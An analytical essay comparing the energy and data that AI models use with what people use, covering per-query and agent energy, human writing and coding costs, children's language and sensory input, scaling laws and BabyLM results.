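For a run the size of Grok 4's, the second term shrinks quickly.

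| Answers before the company retires the model | Training energy per answer |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 310 kWh |
| 1 billion | 310 Wh |
| 100 billion | 3.1 Wh |
| 1 trillion | 0.31 Wh |

Popular services can reach the lower rows of this table. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had about 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, and consumer data from 2025 imply that each sends about 26 messages a week, according to *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026). Together, these figures give about 26 billion messages a week. If one model the size of Grok 4 answered them all, its training would add 12 Wh to each message after a week, 1.2 Wh after ten weeks and 0.23 Wh after a year. The training energy per message is probably higher than this, because companies split their traffic among several models and often replace them within months.

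In the early days of ChatGPT, training accounted for most of the estimated emissions per query. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, assumed 10 million queries a day and a complete retraining every month. They attributed 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide to each query, of which 1.84 grams came from training. Usage has since grown several hundredfold. According to Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, researchers now expect running a model to produce most of its lifetime emissions. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

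The energy used to raise a person can be spread over their working hours in the same way. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the 17.5 MWh used to raise them adds about 220 Wh to each hour, more than twice what their body uses in that hour. Grok 4 would have to do about 1.4 billion hours of human work to bring its training energy down to 220 Wh per hour. That is a year's work for 700,000 full-time employees, but less than an hour and a half for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

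Altman's argument about upbringing is therefore stronger when energy is measured per unit of work than per learner. But spreading the training energy over more use does not make learning more efficient. Training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, regardless of how many people use the model.

### Energy per answer

The best measurement of the energy used to run an AI system comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, monitored the power supplies of the machines running the company's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. This figure includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle spare machines kept for surges in demand, and the data centre's overhead. It excludes training, users' devices and networks outside the data centre. Many earlier studies counted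 little beyond the active AI chips, and by that method the same prompt would use 0.10 Wh.

Altman said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. The number is plausible, but Elsworth and colleagues pointed out that he did not explain how OpenAI calculated it or what it includes.

The median describes a typical prompt, but a few demanding prompts use most of the electricity. Garland and Heneghan simulated six kinds of request on four model designs based on published ones. Ordinary chat requests averaged 0.26 Wh, requests that needed reasoning 1.6 Wh, and deep problem solving 5.5 Wh. Across all requests, the median was 0.30 Wh, close to the companies' figures, but the mean was 0.80 Wh, and the most demanding tenth used 58% of the electricity. They assumed the mix of requests, so the overall mean is less reliable than the averages for each kind.

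Some estimates are much higher. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 tokens of output and a high reasoning setting. This is six times Garland and Heneghan's average for deep problem solving. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to resolve the difference.

Agents use even more energy. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, and each step is a new request to the model. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) analyzed his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session involved 24 requests and 592,000 tokens. He converted tokens to energy using an Epoch AI estimate for an older OpenAI model, assuming that different kinds of token use energy in proportion to Anthropic's prices for them. This calculation, which Couch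 called "napkin math", gave estimates of 41 Wh for a session and 1,300 Wh for a working day with two or three agents running at once.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens of processing. He estimated that this used 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330. That averages 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh per day, and the median session used 600 Wh. About 96% of the tokens came from the agent rereading text it had already processed, which takes less energy than processing new text. Nobody outside the companies knows how much less, and Hausfather's range mostly reflects guesses that rereading takes between 1% and 25% as much. Both men are heavy users, and Hausfather's sessions included large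 data analyses, so these figures are probably well above the average for people who use agents.

Converting the energy figures into time makes Altman's second claim easier to judge. A human brain uses 0.24 Wh in 43 seconds, and a whole body uses that much in about 9 seconds.

| Work done by AI | Energy | Time in which a brain uses as much | Time in which a body uses as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
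| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning request (simulated) | 1.6 Wh | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Deep problem solving (simulated) | 5.5 Wh | 16 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Long GPT-5 prompt, high reasoning | 33.8 Wh | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Coding session (Couch) | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Coding session (Hausfather) | 600 Wh | 30 hours | 6 hours |

The AI uses less energy if a person would need longer than the time shown to do the work equally well. For a typical chatbot question, Altman is right if the person would have to think for more than about a minute, but wrong if they could answer at once. Naming the capital of France takes a person a second or two, during which the brain uses about 0.01 Wh, a small fraction of what the median prompt uses. For agents, the answer depends on how much work they do in a session.

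### A page of text and an hour of code

*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) compares the energy a person and a model use to write a 500-word page. It assumes that a person writes 300 words an hour, a speed that Tomlinson and colleagues had taken from a magazine article about Mark Twain. At that speed the page takes 100 minutes, during which the writer's brain uses 33 Wh and the whole body 167 Wh. The paper estimates that Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, uses 20 Wh for the same page, about 60% as much as the brain and 12% as much as the body. If the first draft is no good, a second would bring the model's total above the brain's.

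That estimate for Llama now looks high. Elsworth and colleagues note that measurements of Llama 3.1, a later model of the same size, range from about 0.3 to 1.7 Wh per prompt, depending on the method. Couch cites Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a 400-word ChatGPT answer. At that rate a 500-word page takes about 0.4 Wh, so the chatbot could write about 80 drafts with the energy a writer's brain uses to write one, or 400 with the energy the whole body uses.

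The person uses more energy here mainly because writing is slow. Twenty watts is very little power, but the person draws it for 100 minutes, whereas ChatGPT took 4.4 seconds to produce 292 words when Tomlinson and colleagues timed it.

AI and human energy use are closer in programming. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post about future electricity demand, suggests that some current software and analysis agents use from the low millions to the low tens of millions of tokens to do a day of human work. If that means 2 to 20 million tokens, then at the rate of about 53 Wh per million calculated from Hausfather's logs, an eight-hour day of work would use roughly 100 to 1,000 Wh, or 13 to 130 Wh per hour of work. That range extends from less than the 20 Wh a programmer's brain uses in an hour to more than the 100 Wh the whole body uses.

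Each of these estimates is the product of two rough numbers, and the energy per token alone is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. Still, they suggest that AI and people now use broadly similar amounts of energy on a long programming task, and that AI uses much less to write a page of text.

### Published comparisons and the replies to them

AI has a much larger lead in the published studies because they include more in the human total. Tomlinson and colleagues assigned the writer a share of an average American's annual carbon emissions, about 15 tonnes, for each hour spent writing. A 250-word page came to about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide, against 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query. They found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

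Ren and colleagues counted only the electricity an average American uses at home, which comes to 0.85 kWh for the 100 minutes, or 44 times their estimate for Llama. If they had counted all the energy an American uses, the ratio would be about 860.

Stefan Pauliuk, an industrial ecologist, objected to the first study in IS4IE's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. (LCA is life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects.) He expected AI to do better per page, but thought the study's method was unsound. A person's annual footprint includes holiday flights, a heated home and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. Pauliuk would count the food and office space the writer uses. He also pointed out that people often generate many AI versions and keep one, while the human writing speed already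 allows for corrections.

Ren and colleagues argue that an employer who hires a writer is in effect "renting a portion of that person's life" and pays a salary that supports all of it, so the energy behind that life should count as part of the energy used for the work. This is a fair way to describe the energy a society uses to have someone available to write, but it is a poor guide to how much energy AI saves, because the writer still eats and heats a home after handing the page to a chatbot.

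In their results, Llama's lead in energy efficiency falls from 44 times over an American writer to 3.4 times over an Indian one, because they assumed that the Indian writer works as fast but uses much less electricity at home. The writing and the model are the same, so by this method a machine's lead over a person grows simply because the person lives in a richer country.

Pauliuk's narrower count might not change the result much, though. *MADP* (2026), a study of automated document processing, assumes 10 square metres per office worker and 160 kWh per square metre a year, or 1,600 kWh per worker. Over 2,000 working hours, that is 0.8 kWh an hour, so a page that takes 100 minutes to write would use 1.3 kWh. This is more than Ren and colleagues attributed to their American writer, so office space can use more energy than the worker's brain and body combined.

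An estimate of the energy AI saves should count only what a person stops using when they stop writing. Concentrating adds about one watt to the brain's power use, or less than 2 Wh over the 100 minutes it takes to write the page, which is still more than a chatbot's 0.4 Wh. The writer's computer adds more, since Tomlinson and colleagues assumed 75 watts for a laptop, or 125 Wh over the same time. That energy is saved if the writer closes the laptop, but not if they use the time to write something else.

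### What the comparison leaves out

TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* objects that Altman, in making his comparison, talked as if people lived only to complete office tasks. This seems right as a moral point, since parents do not raise children for their energy efficiency, but it does not affect the arithmetic. It does weaken the case for dividing the energy used in a person's upbringing by the hours they work, because most of what those twenty years prepare a person for happens outside work.

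Altman compared a trained model's answer with a person's answer. That is fairer than TweakTown suggests when it also accuses him of counting the person's whole life and leaving out the model's training. But because he put the two claims side by side, a listener can add the twenty years to the human answer and nothing to the AI's. If both sides include training, a chatbot with a billion users still compares well, but a model with few users compares very badly.

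Energy for AI also comes on top of the energy people use. The 3 kWh a day that Hausfather's AI use took is more than the 2.4 kWh a human body uses, but only about 1% of the average American's total energy use. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use reached a record in 2025 even as its data centres became more efficient. Ostrovsky puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, whereas eight billion human brains draw about 160 gigawatts in total.

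Speed is part of the reason. When a page takes seconds and costs almost nothing, people ask for pages that nobody would otherwise have written, so total energy use rises even though each page takes less energy. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge this effect but leave it out of their numbers.

Quality is harder to allow for. Ren and colleagues say they did not compare how good the two pages would be, and Tomlinson and colleagues assume that the AI's page is good enough for its purpose. Parity requires equal skill, so a model's total must include the energy used in its failed attempts and by the person who finds the failures. Suppose one in three of Couch's 41 Wh sessions produced working code, and somebody spent 15 minutes checking each attempt. Each success would take 123 Wh of electricity and 75 Wh from the checker's body, which together is about as much as a programmer's body uses in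 two hours. If the programmer could have written the code in one hour, doing it by hand would have used less energy.

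## How much data does a child learn from?

The data a person takes in over a lifetime is harder to measure than their energy use, because nobody has recorded everything a child hears, let alone sees. Researchers record a small part of a childhood and extrapolate.

### Counting words

For decades, researchers measured how much speech children hear by visiting families with a tape recorder and transcribing the tapes by hand. In the best-known study, the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month over about two and a half years. They collected more than 1,300 hours of audio and needed another four years to transcribe and analyse it.

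Many researchers now have the child wear the recorder. *From data to discovery*, a review of the field's tools, describes the most common system, LENA. A small recorder sits in the child's chest pocket all day, and software then sorts the audio into women, men, the child, other children, television, noise and silence. Spoken words are hard for software to count because they run into one another with no clear acoustic marker between them, according to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025). LENA estimates the number of words from the consonants and vowels in clear adult speech, without trying to recognize the words themselves. On 70 hours of audio that people had also transcribed, its totals were on average only 2% lower than those from the transcripts. But it leaves out television, and it cannot distinguish a parent's phone call from a bedtime story.

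The extrapolation is a single multiplication:

words heard by a given age = words per hour × waking hours up to that age

Hart and Risley found that parents in professional families said about 2,150 words an hour to their children, and parents on welfare about 620. Over four years, at 100 waking hours a week, that comes to about 45 million words for the first group and 13 million for the second. The difference became famous in American education as the "30-million-word gap".

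The gap has not held up well. Only six of the 42 families were on welfare, and an hour with a researcher in the room may not be typical. The psychologist Elika Bergelson's group recorded 44 infants in both hour-long videos and day-long audio, and found two to four times as many nouns per minute in the videos. Scaling up a busy hour to a whole day therefore overestimates the total. Douglas Sperry and colleagues later studied 42 children in five American communities and did not find the gap. They also found that counting overheard speech, and speech from relatives other than the main caregiver, raised the totals most for poorer children. Roberta Golinkoff and colleagues replied that young children learn less from overheard speech than from speech addressed to them, a fair objection if the question is what helps children learn to talk.

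Day-long recordings give a much smaller gap. A LENA study of 329 families around Denver put it at about 4 million words by age four, and differences between individual families were much larger. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of recording on a larger scale. Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023) reports that children who heard more adult speech produced more speech, but the researchers found no link between a mother's education and how much her child spoke.

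For a comparison with AI, the average matters more than the gap. Adults near the Denver children spoke about 13,000 words in a 12-hour day, and that number hardly changed as the children grew from five months to four years old. At that rate, a child hears about 19 million words by age four.

### The lowest and highest estimates

AI researchers usually quote the bounds in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023). Frank took a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the language that people around a child produce, which gives 60 million words by age five and 200 million by age twenty. His lower limit, for children in places where adults talk to them little, is 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by five and 30 million by twenty.

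The upper limit draws partly on the Speechome project, which recorded a single infant's home almost continuously for three years. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dupoux, 2016) reports that the project produced 140,000 hours of audio and that researchers transcribed the speech in a little over 3,000 of them. No other child's early language is known in so much detail, but the data cover only one child.

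The lower limit has weaker support. Frank cites *What Do North American Babies Hear* (Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues, 2019), in which people listened to parts of day-long recordings from 61 homes. In those parts, infants heard about 11 minutes an hour of speech that sounded child-directed and 7 minutes of speech between adults. But the researchers deliberately picked stretches of conversation, and they warn that their method cannot measure how much speech a child hears over a day.

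Better evidence that children need few words comes from outside North America. Dupoux estimates that adults speak to a child for 700 to 4,000 hours by age four, or 8 to 44 million words, depending on the community (the lowest figure is for a Maya village). Researchers found that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear less than one minute of child-directed speech per waking hour, about a third of the Maya level, which would come to about 3 million words by age four. The children also overhear other people's conversations, which nobody has counted well. They still grow up speaking their language, so a few million words addressed to a child, plus whatever the child overhears, must be enough.

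*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a newer average of about 561,000 words a month. Frank found that 42 children in transcripts from Hart and Risley's study and the Sperry study heard an average of 1,537 words an hour, and multiplied this by 365 waking hours a month. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.7 times as much. Frank assumes that the rate stays the same as the child grows, and four other sets of recordings showed no significant change between 8 and 36 months.

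| Source | What it counts | Words by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane, scaled from the Maya figure | Speech to the child | 3 million |
| Frank's lower limit | Speech around the child | 5 million |
| Dupoux | Speech to the child | 8 to 44 million |
| Hart and Risley | Speech to the child | 13 million (welfare) to 45 million (professional) |
| Denver recordings | Adult speech near the child | 19 million |
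| Frank's newer average | Mostly speech to the child | 27 million |
| Frank's upper limit | Speech around the child | 48 million |

Within one place, the number of words children hear can vary almost as much as these estimates do. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of 84 two-year-olds, LENA counted between 4,228 and 34,418 adult words a day. Over a month, that would be about 130,000 to a million words, which covers nearly all of Frank's range. Some of this variation comes from families having quiet and talkative days. In Denver, a family's counts from different months were only moderately correlated, so totals over a whole childhood should vary less than counts from single days.

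### Why the total can mislead

Frank's main finding is that the words a child hears are not equally useful to the child, and a total word count does not reflect this. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow as a power of the child's age. If every word heard counted the same, the power would be 1. He fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and found powers between 10.6 and 13.3. At a power of 12, the odds multiply by about 3.5 between 18 and 20 months, although the child has heard only 11% more words. A model with a power of 1 predicted that children would be teenagers before they learned some of the words that toddlers know.

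The evidence is parents' lists of the words their children say, which depend on whether a child can pronounce a word as well as whether they know it. The model also describes the acceleration without explaining it. Still, if a three-year-old learns far more from each word heard than a one-year-old, most of the millions of words heard early on added little to vocabulary directly, though they may have taught the child how to learn later words.

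The totals for adults are much less certain than those for toddlers. The recordings mostly stop by age four, so any figure for age twenty assumes that a teenager hears words at the same rate as an infant. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), a study of whether people could learn a vocabulary by noticing which words go with which situations, used two estimates: 600 words an hour for eight hours a day, and 1,800 words an hour for twelve hours a day. Over 18 years, these come to about 32 million and 142 million words.

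Reading can add as much again. Frank assumed that a keen reader finishes two or three 100,000-word books a week for 10 to 15 years. That is more than 10 million words a year and raises his upper limit at age twenty to about 400 million. Few people read that much, so the "few hundred million words" often quoted for an adult is close to the top of the range, and many adults have probably encountered fewer than 150 million.

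### What the eyes take in

Words are a tiny part of what reaches a child's brain. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun estimated how much data arrives through the eyes by age four:

2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

That is a little over a petabyte, or a thousand terabytes (TB). The text used to train a large language model at the time came to about a fiftieth as many bytes. LeCun used this comparison to argue that AI cannot reach human level by learning from text alone.

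Two of the inputs are sound. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025), a study of how children learn English grammar, added up children's waking hours from published sleep data, and its figures give almost exactly 16,000 hours by age four.

LeCun's rate of 10 bytes a second per optic nerve fibre is too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas while showing them natural scenes, and measured how much information the signals carried. Scaling up to the human eye, they estimated about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre, which is one eighth of LeCun's figure.

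He also counted both eyes in full, although they see mostly the same things. How much the second eye adds is a matter of judgment. If it adds 20%, the two eyes together send

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 = 12 million bits per second

This comes to about 86 TB by age four, one-thirteenth of LeCun's figure. By age twelve, after about 200 million waking seconds, it reaches 300 TB, compared with 4,000 TB by his method.

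Even 86 TB of visual data is about five million times as much as the words a child hears contain. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At five letters a word, the 27 million words that an average child hears by age four hold about 17 megabytes (MB).

Much of that visual data is repetitive, however. A wall looks the same from one second to the next, and the kitchen looks much as it did yesterday. The retina removes some of the repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, so Koch's measurement leaves that part out, but it still includes things the child has already seen many times. Nobody knows how much smaller the total would be without them, partly because nobody has a full record of what a child sees. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*,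 Frank describes a project that put cameras on young children's heads for two hours a week. It collected about 400 hours of video, equal to 8 to 10% of one child's waking hours in one year.

### Ten bits per second

Another way to estimate a person's data is to measure their output. In 2024 the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued that human behaviour conveys information at only about 10 bits per second. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit a letter. They found similar rates for people solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, memorizing digits and playing fast video games. They put the input to the senses at about a billion bits per second, which is higher than the figure above because they measured it at the eye's light-sensitive cells, before the retina compresses the signal.

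If people also learned at 10 bits per second, a twelve-year-old would have taken in about 250 MB, roughly a millionth of what the optic nerves had carried. This would bring the estimate back down to about the amount of data a child gets from language.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, objected that Zheng and Meister had left out most of what the brain does. Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble all take continuous adjustments to many muscles, which people make without thinking. Counting those adjustments would give a much higher rate. Zheng and Meister's figure describes deliberate choices, such as which key to press next, and seems about right for those.

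Another problem with treating 10 bits per second as a data budget is that a rate of action does not limit how fast someone can learn. A child who watches a ball roll under a sofa may learn something about objects without doing anything, and this may not show in the child's behaviour for months. The figure is better evidence of how fast people make decisions than of how much data they have learned from.

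### Growing up without sight or hearing

Blind people miss all the data in LeCun's calculation, yet DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning* quotes Bergelson as saying that blind adults' language skills are "largely indistinguishable" from those of sighted people. This suggests that the volume of sensory data alone doesn't explain human ability. Bergelson's group has found that blind toddlers are on average about half a year behind sighted ones in the words they say, with wide variation. Sight seems to help children start talking, perhaps because they can see what adults are pointing at.

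Deafness shows that the number of bits a sense carries is a poor guide to how much it matters for learning. The nerve from each ear has about 30,000 fibres, 3% as many as the nerve from each eye. Yet a deaf child whose family does not sign may have hardly any access to language for years, and people who first learn a language late often have lasting trouble with its grammar. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth see language instead of hearing it, and they reach the usual milestones at about the same ages as hearing children.

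People who are both deaf and blind would be the strongest test, but the famous cases are ambiguous. Helen Keller, who graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. By then, at average rates, she would have heard about 11 million words and received about 30 TB through her eyes. Deafblindness from birth is rare, and many of its causes also affect the brain, so a child's difficulties may have little to do with missing data.

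Deafblind people still have touch, movement and the company of other people. Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal estimated that about 230,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the skin. If each carried 10 bits a second, like a fibre in the optic nerve, a child would receive about 20 TB through touch by age five. That is a fifth as much as through the eyes, but about a million times the information in the words a child hears. Someone who learns language through fingerspelling in the palm also learns it from another person during a shared activity, and can ask what a word means.

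So a person can become generally capable without the hundred or so terabytes that the eyes provide in early childhood, and LeCun's petabyte cannot be the deciding factor. But no one has ever grown up on language alone, so this evidence does not show whether words would be enough without a body and other people. It also does not show how much evolution had already contributed.

The table compares the estimates, assuming five bits per word, and about 20,600 waking hours by age five and 100,000 by age twenty. Most of the figures for ages above four are extrapolations.

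| What one counts | By age five | By age twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard, Frank's lower limit | 6 million words (4 MB) | 30 million words (20 MB) |
| Adult words near the child, Denver rate | 24 million words (15 MB) | 95 million words (60 MB) |
| Words heard, Frank's newer average | 34 million words (21 MB) | 135 million words (85 MB) |
| Words heard, Frank's upper limit | 60 million words (40 MB) | 200 million words (125 MB) |
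| The same with heavy reading | – | 400 million words (250 MB) |
| Behaviour at 10 bits per second | 90 MB | 450 MB |
| Touch, at 10 bits per second per fibre | 20 TB | 100 TB |
| Sight, corrected | 110 TB | 540 TB |
| Sight, by LeCun's method | 1,500 TB | 7,200 TB |

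## How far does AI training exceed a child's data, and what happens on equal data?

At Frank's average rate, a person hears about 135 million words by age twenty. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, the training sets for these open models contain 11 to 30 trillion words, or 80,000 to 220,000 times as many as the person hears.

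The companies behind the strongest closed models do not publish how much data they train on. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, but gives no source. Patel compares this with the 200 million tokens a person receives by adulthood and calls the gap close to a millionfold. With his numbers, a millionfold gap requires about 200 trillion training tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion would have 75,000 times as much data as a person.

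Other published ratios are far smaller. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition for data-efficient models, puts the gap at three or four orders of magnitude. In his Stanford Engineering interview, Michael Frank compared the 500 billion words behind GPT-3 with about 15 million for a 16-month-old, a ratio of about 33,000. The ratios differ mostly because they compare different models with people of different ages and habits.

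| Model | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (500 billion words) | Average 20-year-old (135 million words) | 3,700 |
| Llama 3.1 (11 trillion words) | Keen reader aged 20 (400 million) | 28,000 |
| GPT-3 | 16-month-old (15 million) | 33,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | Average 20-year-old | 83,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout (30 trillion words) | Average 20-year-old | 220,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20-year-old who heard very little speech (30 million) | 1,000,000 |

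If sight counted as data, a child would take in more than an AI model does in training, since 40 trillion tokens take up only about 80 TB at two bytes each. But the abilities of blind people suggest that sight does not explain the gap.

None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the model and the child do not end up with the same skills. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bigger is not always better* that large training sets contain dozens of languages, and that 17% of Llama 3's was computer code. A model that has read 11 trillion words knows more law, chemistry and Portuguese than anyone who has heard 135 million words, but probably less about physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. To measure sample efficiency, researchers have to train a model on as much data as a child receives and see how far it falls short of the child, or find the smallest dataset on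 which it matches the child at a particular task.

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of data. After pretraining, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Patel says that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. If a company set a million tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write 5 trillion tokens, a third of Llama 3.1's training set. It is debatable whether this output counts as data, since the model produced it and the 135 million words also leave out a person's own speech and rough work. The examples and marking guides that human experts write for these tasks clearly count, and Patel says each skill takes hundreds of experts.

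### Would a big enough model need as little data as a person?

One popular explanation for the gap is the brain's larger size. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, whereas Patel assumes a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, and a standard formula gives the reduction.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team then built:

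loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28.

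Training takes computation in proportion to N × D. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer who makes the model 1% bigger must therefore use about 1% less text. The bigger model shrinks the size term by *a* percent of itself, and the smaller dataset raises the data term by *b* percent of itself. At the best split between the two, these changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is then b/a times as large as the data term, so together they come to

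(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the developer can cut the data to some smaller amount D′ at which the data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Rearranging gives the saving in data:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original constants, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Patel puts it at about ten. A brain-sized model would save less data than an infinite one. Going from 5 trillion parameters to 10^14 cuts the data needed by a factor of about 4.5, and going to 10^15 cuts it by a factor of 6.5.

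In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments, found a problem with the original fit, and estimated *a* at 0.348 and *b* at 0.366. Their constants give a saving of 7.1. As *b* falls towards zero, the saving rises only towards e^(1/a), which is about 19 when *a* is 0.34. A saving of 100,000 would require *a* to be below 0.09, so enlarging a model would have to improve it far more slowly than in either fit. If the law holds, today's open models would therefore still use about 10,000 to 26,000 times as many words as a person, even with unlimited parameters.

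This extrapolation may well not hold. The models in the original experiments had at most 16 billion parameters and saw each piece of text about once, usually with many tokens for every parameter. A brain has more than half a million synapses for every token of language its owner has heard by age twenty. An artificial network with that ratio could memorize its whole training set, and the experiments did not test how well it would then handle new sentences. The formula also adds a size term to a data term, which was a modelling choice. A formula in which size and data interact might fit the same experiments equally well and give a very different answer this far outside their range.

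Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve. That seems plausible to me, but only as a statement about present methods.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, a group of linguists and computer scientists has run the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train language models on no more than 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). At Frank's average rate, a child hears 10 million words by 18 months and 100 million by about age fifteen. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules and lists the contents of the official 100-million-word corpus: 28 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Wikipedia's simplified English edition, and the rest from adult conversation. Teams may substitute other text.

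The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which reviews the challenge, treats a score near 90% as human level. Individual adults scored roughly that, and the pooled answers of 20 adults scored 96%.

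| Year | Leading entries on language tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | Each layer of the network draws on a mixture of all earlier layers | 80% on BLiMP from 10 million words |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | Training mixes next-word prediction with filling in blanks | 81% from 10 million words, 86% from 100 million |
| 2025 | AMLM-Hard-Decay (10 million words), Simple Diffusion (100 million) | Both choose which words to blank out according to how hard they are to predict | 58.3 and 58.4 on an average of several language tests |
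| 2026 | Qiushi Engine's model (10 million words), top of the public leaderboard on 8 September | Training text includes compact restatements of other passages | 42.25 on an average of nine measures |

The averages for 2025 and 2026 use different tests, so they cannot show a decline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline. With 10 million words of training data, the 2025 winner beat it by one point. With 100 million, GPT-BERT scored as high as 63.0 and no entrant matched it.

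Progress on grammar seems to have stalled since 2024. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores on the public leaderboard in May 2026 were 80.75% for English from about 100 million words, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. A rule change is part of the reason. In the first two years, teams could train on the text as many times as they liked, and the 2024 results showed that more computation brought higher scores. Since 2025, models may see at most 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the text. Teams also now compete on a broader mix of tests. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading entries in the smaller track scored only 67% to 73% on BLiMP. The team's automated research system, Qiushi Engine, built the model in the last row.

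Equal data also does not mean equal computation. The organizers' larger GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain running at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much in about 20 minutes. BabyLM therefore tests what a tiny network learns from roughly as many words as a child hears, and a team that used far more computation on the same words might get better results.

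### What a model learns from a child's budget

A model trained on about as much data as a child gets learns most of the basic grammar that BLiMP tests. Wilcox and colleagues write that the best 2023 models scored a few percentage points below people. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some of the 2025 models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta trained on trillions of tokens. So for this skill, the gap in data needs between people and machines is probably closer to tenfold than to a hundred-thousandfold.

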